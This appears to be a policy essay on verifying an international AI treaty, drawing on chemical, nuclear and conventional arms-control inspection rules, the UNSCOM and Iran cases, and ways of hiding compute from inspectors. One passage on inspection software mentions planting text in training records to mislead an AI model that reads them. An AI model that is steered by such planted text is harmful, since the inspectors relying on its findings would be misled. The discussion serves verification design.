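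Some problems will also have innocent causes. In Perry and Zhukov's example, a blizzard delays a Russian train beyond the time allowed for moving a warhead. Russia would flag the exception and explain it, and the United States could accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission. State A would need a similar procedure for a site that had burned down or received new chips since the last declaration.

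The random numbers need as much protection as the list. If State A lost them, it could not open even its true entries, so the treaty should treat a loss as a refusal to open them. If the rival stole them, it could go back to guessing and match every entry within minutes. State A could divide the entries and random numbers among three custodians so that any two could open them together but one alone would learn nothing. That would prevent State A from blocking an opening, but two custodians might conspire against it.

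### Lies and omissions under seal

A seal proves that State A has not changed its statement, but the statement may have been false or incomplete from the beginning. If State A left out a 41st site, the rival could open all 40 entries, find them all accurate and still know nothing about the missing site.

The North Korean grid lets the rival check a suspected omission. Suppose satellites find a guarded building with an unusually large power line. The rival names the coordinates, and State A must open the entry for that point. If the entry is empty, State A has already committed to the claim that no AI site is there, and it can't add one now. Philippe and colleagues propose that inspectors then go to the building. If the entry describes a site, the inspectors would wait for a planned visit.

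In the second case, State A has confirmed the location of a classified site to a rival that only suspected it. With unlimited questions, the rival could ask about every large building in the country and reconstruct the list. The treaty would have to limit the number of questions or require some evidence for each one. Even then, the grid would help only with buildings the rival had noticed.

### Sealed records of AI training

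A state could seal a record of what its chips did as well as a list of where they are. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposed that AI chips should occasionally log a digest of the model they were training. The developer would keep the full training record, and inspectors could later check whether the logged digests matched a permitted run.

Scher, who later co-wrote the MIRI draft, and Thiergart built on this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) with a method they call compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of everything its chips have worked on, and inspectors confirm it by methods such as re-running part of the work. The owner then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. They also describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could save snapshots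 of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work.

Keeping such records is a much larger task than sealing a list of 40 sites. Suppose State A spends 48 days training a one-terabyte model and seals a snapshot every hour. The 1,152 digests take up only 37 kilobytes, but State A also has to store more than a thousand terabytes of snapshots, because the digests are useless to an inspector without them.

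The records also have to account for nearly all of the chips' time. At the rate assumed throughout, State A's classified chips can perform about $7.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in a year. If its records covered 95% of that, the remaining $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would be too little for a run of $10^{26}$ but enough for 38 runs at the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$. To rule out even one run of that size, the records would have to cover almost 99.9%.

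State A could also seal a false record that shows its chips training a weather model when they were training something else, so trust in a sealed log depends on trust in the device that wrote it. Baker and colleagues propose chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis, but warn that technical problems remain unsolved and that one side may not trust the chips' suppliers. They would add separate devices that monitor the network between chips or measure power use, so that a false log would have to match independent readings. They expect that a determined state could get around both the chips and the added devices until researchers make substantial progress.

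Opening records late is also a bigger problem for AI training than for warheads. A warhead that State A hid in 2027 would probably still exist in 2030, and inspectors could demand its destruction. If State A opened a 2027 training record in 2030 and it revealed a forbidden run, its military might have been using the model for three years, and State A could have made any number of copies. The prospect of exposure might still deter State A from starting the run, but only if its leaders expected the rival to select that record for opening and the penalty to matter three years later.

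## Declared site lists and controlled access for inspectors

Governments hand over an unsealed list of sites when they join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a rival can read it right away. They protect their other secrets by limiting what the list covers, who may read it and what inspectors may see.

### What a chemical declaration contains

A new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it has. For each storage site, it gives the coordinates, a diagram and an inventory of the chemicals and munitions. It must also declare plants that have made chemical weapons since 1946, and laboratories and test ranges used mainly to develop them. For a laboratory, it gives the location but only the "general scope" of the work. States have declared 97 production facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

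A declaration covers only the parts of a military base that hold the weapons the treaty controls. If an army keeps mustard gas at a base that also repairs secret aircraft, it declares the bunkers that hold the gas and does not mention the aircraft.

For many of the sites that inspectors visit regularly, the state and the OPCW negotiate a facility agreement. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires each agreement to specify which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they take samples and which instruments they may use. The two sides can then discuss disagreements about access before inspectors arrive.

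State A's entry for one classified site might give its coordinates, a capacity of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the description "trains and runs AI models for a military service". Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, State A would also have to update its chip register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and wait for the technical body to approve the move. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction.

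### Who may read it

A confidential declaration can still reach a state's rivals, because the OPCW routinely passes declarations to its almost 200 other members. Each member must protect a declaration according to its level of secrecy, and the members have adopted three levels: OPCW Restricted, OPCW Protected and OPCW Highly Protected. A state can have a document it supplies treated as confidential, and the OPCW needs that state's consent to publish anything except general information that the members agree to release.

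OPCW employees see confidential material only if their work requires it. Where possible, they store it in a form that does not identify the facility. Photographs and plans that inspectors need at only one site can stay locked up there.

The OPCW must notify a country at least 30 days before an employee gets clearance to see confidential information about activities there. The country's government can use that time to check the person's background and raise objections, but the rule does not give it a veto. For inspectors, notice of their proposed appointment serves the same purpose.

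OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after their employment ends, and the annex also forbids them to disclose secrets at any time after they leave. If a member alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate and, in a serious case, can waive the employee's immunity so that a court can try them. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff.

These rules would not be enough for State A. If almost 200 governments had the coordinates of its six classified sites, State A would have to assume that every capable intelligence service had them too. Under an AI treaty, a few states could receive the full entries and everyone else a shorter version. The MIRI draft does not allow the technical body to withhold anything from the United States or China, so need-to-know rules would not protect either power from the other.

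### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine OPCW inspections cover declared sites. If a member suspects a violation somewhere else, it can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The request must describe the suspected violation and include the information that led to the suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to block the request, which takes a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

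The accuser may withhold the exact location at first. The table shows the next steps under Part X of the treaty's verification annex, reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The times are the latest the rules allow, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country.

| Hour | Step |
|---|---|
| –12 | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 0 | The inspectors arrive and present their mandate |
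| 12 | The host begins recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and begin watching the exits |
| 108 | The host lets the inspectors inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The perimeter is the line around the area that the accuser wants inspected. It must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. The host can propose a different line, for example to keep instruments farther from a sensitive building, but its line must enclose all of the requested area and should normally stay close to it. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's line becomes final. The host can gain time by disputing the line, but it must still let the inspectors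 into the requested area.

While they wait, the inspectors can work in a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter, where they may take samples of air, soil and waste water. They photograph the traffic and may inspect departing vehicles, although the host can limit what they see. They may not search people or private cars.

The host can learn the location up to 120 hours before the inspectors enter. A chemist would struggle to remove every trace of nerve agent from a building's walls and drains in that time. State A could delete the records of a training run much faster, and a one-terabyte model fits on a drive that an employee could carry out without being searched. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could even start a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP after the notice arrived and finish it in 69 hours.

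Inspectors get into declared sites sooner than undeclared ones. The host must bring them to the perimeter of a declared chemical plant within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of at most three hours. With the 12 hours' notice, entry can take up to 39 hours, in which the same State A site could perform only about $5.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. An AI treaty with these deadlines would give a state about three times as long to cheat at a site it had left off its list as at a declared one.

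### Covered equipment and sampled rooms

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which the IAEA's Additional Protocol also uses. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's schedules or their breakdown products, so that the laboratory does not also learn the recipe for a secret rocket fuel. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room.

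The host can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of the buildings, or of the rooms in a building, to inspect. This protects most of the rooms, but the host cannot safely hide anything in any of them because it does not know which ones the inspectors will pick.

If the host gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion in some other way. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security but may not use them to conceal a violation. The inspectors must report how much access they had and how far the restrictions prevented them from doing their job, so there will be a record if the host covers everything.

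Inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods and may not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to the suspicion. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it.

### Practice inspections and the lack of real ones

Britain tested these ideas at its own military sites while the treaty was under negotiation. British officials concluded that managed access could usually resolve a suspicion about chemical weapons without exposing other secrets, even at very sensitive sites. But the tests were easier than real inspections, because nobody at the sites was trying to hide a chemical weapon. The OPCW has since run mock inspections. No government is known to have held a similar test at a classified AI data center.

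No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, though members have repeatedly accused one another of violations. In April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on an apartment building in Douma, Syria, killing about 43 people (Greengarden, 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The OPCW investigated through a fact-finding mission it had set up for Syria in 2014. After the 2018 Novichok attack in England, Britain asked the OPCW to help identify the poison but did not request an inspection in Russia.

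Governments rarely explain why they have not used their right to request an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A request is a public accusation, and the accused may respond with one of its own. The accuser has to share some of its evidence, which could expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the host has moved the weapons, or the accuser has picked the wrong building, the inspectors will find nothing and their report will help the guilty state. Every year without a request also makes the first one look more hostile.

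The decision to investigate rests with governments, because OPCW staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded members in October 2025 (OPCW statement, 2025). Since 2003, members have asked the staff to stay ready for a challenge inspection, a request quoted in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Staying ready costs money, and by November 2026 the organization was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its share (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

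An AI treaty could make the first inspection request less dramatic by giving each party a yearly quota of short-notice visits that require no accusation, as New START did with its 18 inspections. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but each requires "credible information" and the consent of both the United States and China.

### The American power to refuse

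Members of the convention may not refuse a challenge inspection. The United States gave itself that power in a law of October 1998, eighteen months after joining. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, the president may deny a request to inspect any facility in the country after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The same law forbids anyone else to obstruct an authorized inspection.

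Separately, if someone withholds consent to a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause and a specific description of the place. The judge would need to see evidence or reasons from the accusing state. Part X makes some allowance for this rule by letting a host take account of constitutional limits on searches. It makes none for the president's power, because it handles national security through managed access and still requires the host to resolve the suspicion.

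Arms control specialists, including Amy Smithson, then at the Stimson Center, criticized the law soon after it passed. They argued that it contradicted the treaty and would encourage other countries to copy it, since the United States could hardly complain if Iran or Russia refused inspectors on the same grounds. Critics also objected to a provision that prevents inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad.

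U.S. law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection that "may" threaten national security, a low threshold that almost any visit to a secret base would meet. The refusal must be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the law does not require the president to offer the inspectors anything in return. A refusal on these terms would be legal in the United States but would still break the treaty. No president has had to rule on a challenge inspection.

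State A's parliament could pass a similar law after its diplomats had signed an AI treaty with no right of refusal. The other parties could guard against this by asking to see each country's implementing law before the treaty takes effect.

### Sensitive points in the European agreements

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) dealt with refusals more openly. An inspected state could designate any equipment, structure or location as a "sensitive point" and delay, limit or refuse access to it. The state had to say whether the sensitive point held any treaty-limited weapons and, if so, how many of each type. It also had to show or declare these weapons and take steps to satisfy the inspectors that there were no more. Inspectors had no general right to enter rooms with doors less than two meters wide, because a tank would not fit through them.

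The Vienna Document also lets a host keep inspectors out of sensitive points and restricted areas. These should be as few and as small as possible, and the host may not use them to prevent inspection of military activities it must report. But the host decides where they are, and no agency can overrule it.

State A could make good use of the CFE version. Suppose it closes one hall of a data center and declares that 2,000 H100-equivalents are inside. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they need about 2.8 megawatts. If inspectors measure 7 megawatts on the power line to the hall, State A has to explain the difference. The test is rough, because more efficient chips would deliver more computing for the same power. The rule about doors has no useful equivalent for servers, which fit through almost any door.

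### Inside a classified data center

Managed access works for chemical weapons because most of what a host wants to hide is irrelevant to the inspection. Inspectors looking for nerve agents don't need to see the host's computers, so the host covers them or logs them off. Inspectors at an AI data center, however, need to examine the computers themselves.

How serious this is depends on what the inspectors have to find out. Counting chips requires little access. A site with 10,000 H100s has 1,250 servers if each holds eight chips. Suppose State A has secretly put faster chips in one server out of ten. If the inspectors open 30 servers at random, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one with the faster chips. They can do this with the machines switched off and the screens covered.

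Finding out what the chips have been computing requires much more access. Before larger training runs, the MIRI draft requires supervised access to the training data, with a log of who looked at what and protection against copying. Inspectors may read the data and code at the site or through a secure system approved by the technical body, but they may not remove storage devices. Even with these controls, inspectors could remember what State A's intercepted messages were about.

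The draft would also permanently monitor declared sites, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. This suits computing better than an 84-hour visit, because a training run can begin the day after the inspectors leave. A host has 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, and during that time officials may search people as well as vehicles leaving the site. That would make it harder to carry a drive out, but someone could still send a model out over the network.

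*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the 2024 study by Scher and Thiergart, suggests that states can prevent some of these conflicts by choosing sites carefully. States should not build AI data centers inside sensitive military installations, because an inspector on the way to the chips could learn unrelated secrets. They should also keep AI chips apart from other large computers, whose electricity use would make power measurements hard to interpret. Scher and Thiergart rate both measures as highly feasible within one or two years.

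This is good advice for new buildings. If State A puts its next cluster outside the fence of a submarine base, with its own gate and power line, inspectors won't have to pass the submarines. But its intelligence service would have to send secret data to a building outside the base's defenses, and an enemy could identify the building more easily. Moving the six existing sites would be expensive. The timing matters for the United States because the secure AI facilities that the White House called for in June 2026 will be much easier to separate from other secret work before construction starts.

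Another way to reduce intrusion is to inspect fewer sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets. That would reassure companies, but a government that wanted to cheat could spread its secret work across smaller sites.

### Sites missing from the list

A list of declared sites makes it easier for the rival to prove a violation. If the treaty requires State A to declare every large cluster, an undeclared one is a violation whatever it is computing. Inspectors at a suspected site therefore only have to establish that the chips are there, although the rival still has to know where to send the inspectors.

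Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data center of that size needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. The table combines their assessment with the time each site would need for a forbidden run, at the 40% utilization assumed throughout.

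| H100-equivalents at the site | Can satellites find it if nobody tries to hide it? | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | Often not | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | No | 290 days | 79 years |

A single site too small for satellites to find would take years to exceed a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP, but it could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$ in a month. Several small sites working together would be faster.

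The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single public study of a computer program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues also think that agencies can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but say it is unclear whether they could find sites of 1,000.

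All these estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government tries hard to hide one, nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. State A's six classified sites, with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, are at the bottom of that range.

Sales records offer a separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for many hidden clusters, but the unaccounted-for number should shrink as old chips wear out if the treaty tracks every new one from the factory. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than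 searching for secret buildings.

Baker and colleagues would add the records of companies that supply other specialized data center equipment. They also suggest checking declared data centers for hidden rooms, since a second cluster inside a known site would not show up as a new building.

People who work at a hidden site may be the best source of information about it. The MIRI draft would protect anyone who reports concealed chips in good faith, including public officials. Their government could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for it, and other parties would offer them and their families asylum. For a classified site, State A would have to promise not to punish its own intelligence officers for telling a foreign body about a secret program. Most governments would find this at least as hard to accept as a visit from inspectors.

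## Who may inspect, and under whose escort

Inspectors will remember whatever covers and locked rooms do not hide, and the host cannot be sure that no inspector works for a foreign intelligence service. Most arms control treaties therefore let the host object to individual inspectors, accompany them and examine their equipment.

### Rules for refusing an inspector

The IAEA needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends there. Under the standard safeguards agreement, which FAS reproduces, a state may object when the agency proposes someone or at any later time, and the text does not require it to give a reason. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors. An older IAEA document on inspectors gives the state 30 days to answer each proposal. Under the Additional Protocol, a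 state that has not objected within three months is considered to have consented, and, as NTI notes, inspectors' visas must last at least a year.

The INF Treaty gave governments more freedom to reject resident inspectors than short-term ones. In June 1988, thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the gates of a missile plant, and Americans did the same at Votkinsk, near the Urals, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Either government could reject a proposed resident within 20 days without explanation, presumably because a spy who lived near a missile plant could do more harm than one who visited for a day. As Greco points out, it could not freely reject inspectors who made short visits. To remove one, it had to claim that the person had broken the inspection rules, had a criminal record or had been expelled before.

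START kept this distinction. New START had no resident monitors, and a host could object to an inspector only on limited grounds, such as a conviction, an expulsion or an indictment on its territory. These grounds limited the host less than they appear to, because the host decided whom to prosecute or expel. The main restraint on the host was that the other side could reject its inspectors in the same way.

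Under the CFE treaty, any member could have any name deleted from another member's list of inspectors. An inspector could be a national of any member state and join any member's team. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* gives the example of a Soviet inspector whom Germany accepts and the United States refuses. Germany would have to let him into the country, but the United States could keep him out of an American site there.

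Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector and need not give a reason. It can also object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has given notice of an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from that inspection team.

| Agreement | Maximum number of names | Refusal without a reason | Limit on repeated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
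| IAEA safeguards | None | Yes, at any time | Referral to the Board |
| INF | 200 inspectors, 200 resident monitors | Only for resident monitors | None for resident monitors |
| START | 400 inspectors, 300 resident monitors | Only for resident monitors | None for resident monitors |
| New START | 300 | No | Only listed grounds count |
| CFE | 400 per state | Yes, at any time | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None | Yes, but not for an inspection already announced | State must accept enough inspectors for rotation; referral to the Executive Council |

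None of these agreements expressly lets a host refuse a whole nationality. But where a host can refuse inspectors without giving reasons, it can reject everyone from one country without citing nationality. It could not do so under the three US-Russian treaties, which required inspectors to be citizens of the country that sent them. For challenge inspections, the chemical weapons treaty itself bars nationals of both the accusing and accused countries from the team.

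### Escorts, cameras and silence

Inspectors under the INF Treaty were escorted almost everywhere. The inspection protocol, reproduced by FAS, gave the host's escorts, who included site staff, discretion over the inspectors' movements. Resident monitors could travel up to 50 kilometers from the plant with permission, but only for leisure. New START went further, allowing inspectors to speak to site staff only through the escort.

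The escorts examined all equipment at the airport each time inspectors brought it in, and impounded anything that had no use in the inspection. Between visits the equipment stayed in a store that neither side could open without the other. New START listed approved models, which the host would normally accept, but the host could still challenge a device that someone might have modified.

INF inspectors were not allowed to take photographs themselves. If they wanted one, an escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, which produced two prints, one for each side. For some inspections the host also made all the measurements, and a member of each side signed the results. The inspectors could choose what to record and watch the host record it, but could not secretly photograph anything else.

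OPCW inspectors have more freedom. The treaty's verification annex, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows them to bring their own approved instruments, communicate with headquarters in code, and interview anyone who works at the site as long as the host's representatives are present. The host may turn away a device that lacks the right documents or does not match its description. Escorts may accompany the team but must not delay it.

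Inspectors must keep what they learn secret even after they leave the job. Under the INF Treaty, an inspector's own government could release what the inspector had learned. Under New START, release also required the host's consent, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. These rules kept secrets from the public, but the inspector still reported to the government of the host's main rival. An IAEA inspector works for the agency, which may not pass confidential findings to other states. Greco wrote in 1991 that alleged misconduct by IAEA staff had been rare and not very serious.

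### American inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had no right to refuse any of its inspectors. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts, and the United States also supplied a U-2 spy plane.

On 29 October 1997, Iraq gave UNSCOM's American staff a week to leave. It accused them of spying and accused the United States of using the commission to prolong economic sanctions. The Security Council answered that Iraq could not choose inspectors by nationality, and on 12 November it banned Iraqi officials who obstructed the inspections from traveling abroad. The next day Iraq expelled the six American inspectors still in the country. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, withdrew most of the others rather than continue without the Americans.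 Russia persuaded Iraq to back down, and the inspectors, including Americans, returned on 21 November.

Iraq's suspicion turned out to be partly right. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. In March, The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and that the equipment had picked up Iraqi military communications for almost three years without the commission's knowledge. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. American officials said their intelligence support was meant to help the commission find hidden weapons.

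The two purposes were hard to separate. UNSCOM had also run its own eavesdropping operation to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, and the security services it listened to also protected Saddam Hussein. The intercepted conversations could therefore help inspectors track documents being moved, but could also help bomber pilots target Hussein as he moved.

By then UNSCOM had left Iraq. It withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not trade inspection findings for it.

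Expelling six Americans would not have removed the listening equipment. Iraq might have found it with a technical check at the border, but it had to let UNSCOM bring in equipment freely. A host worried about spying therefore needs the right to examine instruments at least as much as the right to refuse inspectors.

### Iran's withdrawals

Iran had the right to refuse inspectors, and in September 2023 it used that right to withdraw its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. It had removed another one shortly before. The IAEA (2023) stated that Iran had effectively excluded about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country, including experts with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. AFP reported that eight French and German inspectors were affected.

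Iran's foreign ministry called the exclusion of inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). The ministry complained that the four governments had used the IAEA's Board for their own purposes. It did not publicly accuse the excluded inspectors of any particular act of spying. The four governments replied that Iran was undermining the agency's ability to do its job.

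Iran had acted within its legal rights, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in November 2023 that the exclusions were unprecedented and contrary to the cooperation that safeguards require. The safeguards agreement's only remedy for repeated refusals depended on a political decision by the Board, which took no action at that meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. A year later, Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors.

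The dispute is now about whether inspectors can visit important sites at all. Iran has not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. A second war began in February 2026. In June, Grossi said that a deal between Iran and the United States would give inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans for that, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

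In November, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The four Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting on 19 November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim instead of the aggressor (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

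### Limits on the veto

The most useful inspectors are often the ones a host has most reason to fear. Someone who has designed centrifuges can tell whether a pipe is in the wrong place, but can also learn the most from a rival's design. A host may refuse such an expert to hide a violation or to keep out a spy, and nobody can tell from the refusal which reason it had.

A larger pool of inspectors helps only if it contains enough specialists. Suppose an AI treaty has 200 inspectors, 20 of whom have trained large models, and lets State A refuse up to 10% of the pool. State A could then refuse all 20 of those specialists. If the limit applied separately to each specialty, State A could refuse only two of them. The limit should also count everyone State A currently excludes, since otherwise State A could refuse two more each year.

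State A could refuse a limited number of inspectors without giving reasons, much as lawyers in some countries may reject a few jurors. To refuse any more, it would have to show evidence of a crime or a breach of the rules to a panel that it did not control. State A could therefore keep out a few people it suspected but could not accuse without revealing a source, though this would not protect it if a rival had recruited many of the inspectors.

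Deadlines for accepting inspectors matter more for AI than for uranium. If State A takes 30 days to refuse an inspector and another 30 to refuse the replacement, its six classified sites can perform about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP during those 60 days, enough for a training run that breaks a limit of $10^{26}$. An AI treaty should therefore settle the list of inspectors in advance and copy the chemical treaty's ban on removing anyone from an announced inspection. Visas can also cause delays. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which is not yet in force, gives a state 48 hours to issue one to an accepted inspector. If State A still left an inspector's post empty, the treaty could bar new training runs at the site until somebody filled it.

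### Who could inspect a secret data center

An expert could learn more from visiting one of State A's server halls than an untrained visitor, who would see rows of noisy cabinets. The expert might recognize a chip that State A had not announced, or work out from the cables how many chips could train one model together. In a large training run, thousands of chips often calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls with each step. With a suitable meter, the expert might time the steps and make a rough guess at how efficient the training was.

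Inspectors walking through a data center can't read the code that contains the training method. State A could therefore accept different people for different tasks. Technicians who know server hardware but have never trained a large model could count State A's chips. The treaty body would send a specialist in AI training only if the count was suspicious or if inspectors had to examine a training run. State A would have less reason to refuse the technicians, and fewer specialists would see its secrets.

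Even so, the treaty would need many inspectors. Keeping one on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for shifts and leave. Two inspectors on duty at each of State A's 40 sites would require 400 people, more than the IAEA's inspectorate of roughly 300. The six classified sites alone would need 60.

There are probably enough hardware technicians, since many companies run data centers. Specialists would be much harder to find, because most people who have trained the largest models work for a few AI companies, and most others with relevant experience work for governments, including intelligence services. Universities have many AI researchers but seldom have the computing power to train models of that size.

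An inspector on loan from a company might take State A's methods back to a competitor, and one on loan from an intelligence service would recreate UNSCOM's problem. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would leave much of that risk in place, because it lets the United States and China build their inspections on their intelligence agencies. A treaty body could employ its own specialists and bar them from working for AI developers for, say, two years after they leave. The field changes so quickly that many of the secrets they learned might be out of date by then, but their skills would be too, so the body would have to pay them very well.

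State A might prefer inspectors from among its own citizens who already hold security clearances. They could read the training code without exposing it to a foreigner, but the rival would have little reason to believe them. State A could threaten their careers or revoke their clearances, which would in effect give it a veto over their findings. They would be more useful as operators, like the INF escorts who operated instant cameras for the inspectors. A foreign inspector would choose a server and watch while a cleared citizen ran an agreed test on it and showed only the result.

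Software could do some of the inspection. It could examine State A's training records inside the site, report whether a run had exceeded the limit, and be erased before anyone removed the machine. Unlike a human inspector, it would have no ties to a former employer and could not later work for a competitor. Both sides would still have to check its code and the computer it ran on. State A would worry that the rival had hidden a way to send secrets out, as American technicians did with UNSCOM's camera system. The rival would worry that State A was giving the software false records, or had planted text in the real ones to mislead an AI model that read them.

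The two sides could agree on one version of the software and record its digest, so that either could later detect a change. But every update would need a new examination, and the people best able to find a hidden flaw would be the same scarce specialists.

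## Disputes over sensitive sites in Iraq and Iran

A government that has accepted every inspector on a team can still refuse to let them into a particular building. Iraq did this repeatedly in the 1990s, and Iran has done it several times since 2012. Both governments said the sites were too sensitive to open, and both had some reason to say so besides hiding weapons.

### Iraq's first refusals

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometers. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had and where. UNSCOM, the UN's special commission, could inspect the declared places and any others it chose, and the rules made no exception for national security. Its inspectors could travel anywhere without notice, copy records and interview people, according to the United Nations'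 *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996).

Iraq unilaterally restricted inspectors' access to some sites. In July 1992 it kept them out of the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad, where they expected to find weapons records. A new team got in more than three weeks later and found nothing. In March 1996 Iraq delayed inspectors at five sites for up to 17 hours. That June it barred a team from several sites on national security grounds, and on 12 June the Security Council unanimously demanded immediate access.

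The next day Iraq blocked the team at two military sites southwest of Baghdad. When UNSCOM sent a helicopter on 14 June, the Iraqi pilot on board refused to let it fly over one of them because the site was "sensitive", according to the United Nations' *Report by the Chief Inspector of UNSCOM 150 on the helicopter incident* (1996). Iraqi officials had received notice of the flight area the day before and had not objected.

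Iraq had a real security concern, but the inspectors also had reason to be suspicious. According to the Washington Institute, an American research group, the Special Republican Guard both protected Saddam Hussein's government and oversaw the hiding of weapons. Inspectors investigating the hiding therefore had to enter the Guard's bases.

### The June 1996 rules

Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who then led UNSCOM, agreed on a compromise in Baghdad with Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz on 22 June. Iraq accepted that UNSCOM could inspect any site, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate security concerns". At sites Iraq called sensitive, the inspectors would wait for a senior Iraqi official while UNSCOM watched the exits from the ground and the site from a helicopter. Only a few inspectors would go in at first.

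Ekéus later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that this allowed "some delay" without giving up control of the site. According to his statement in the Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, every member of the Security Council except the United States and Britain welcomed the rules. Hans Blix, who later led the inspections, wrote that both the Americans and Iraq saw the rules as a limit on rights the Council had already granted.

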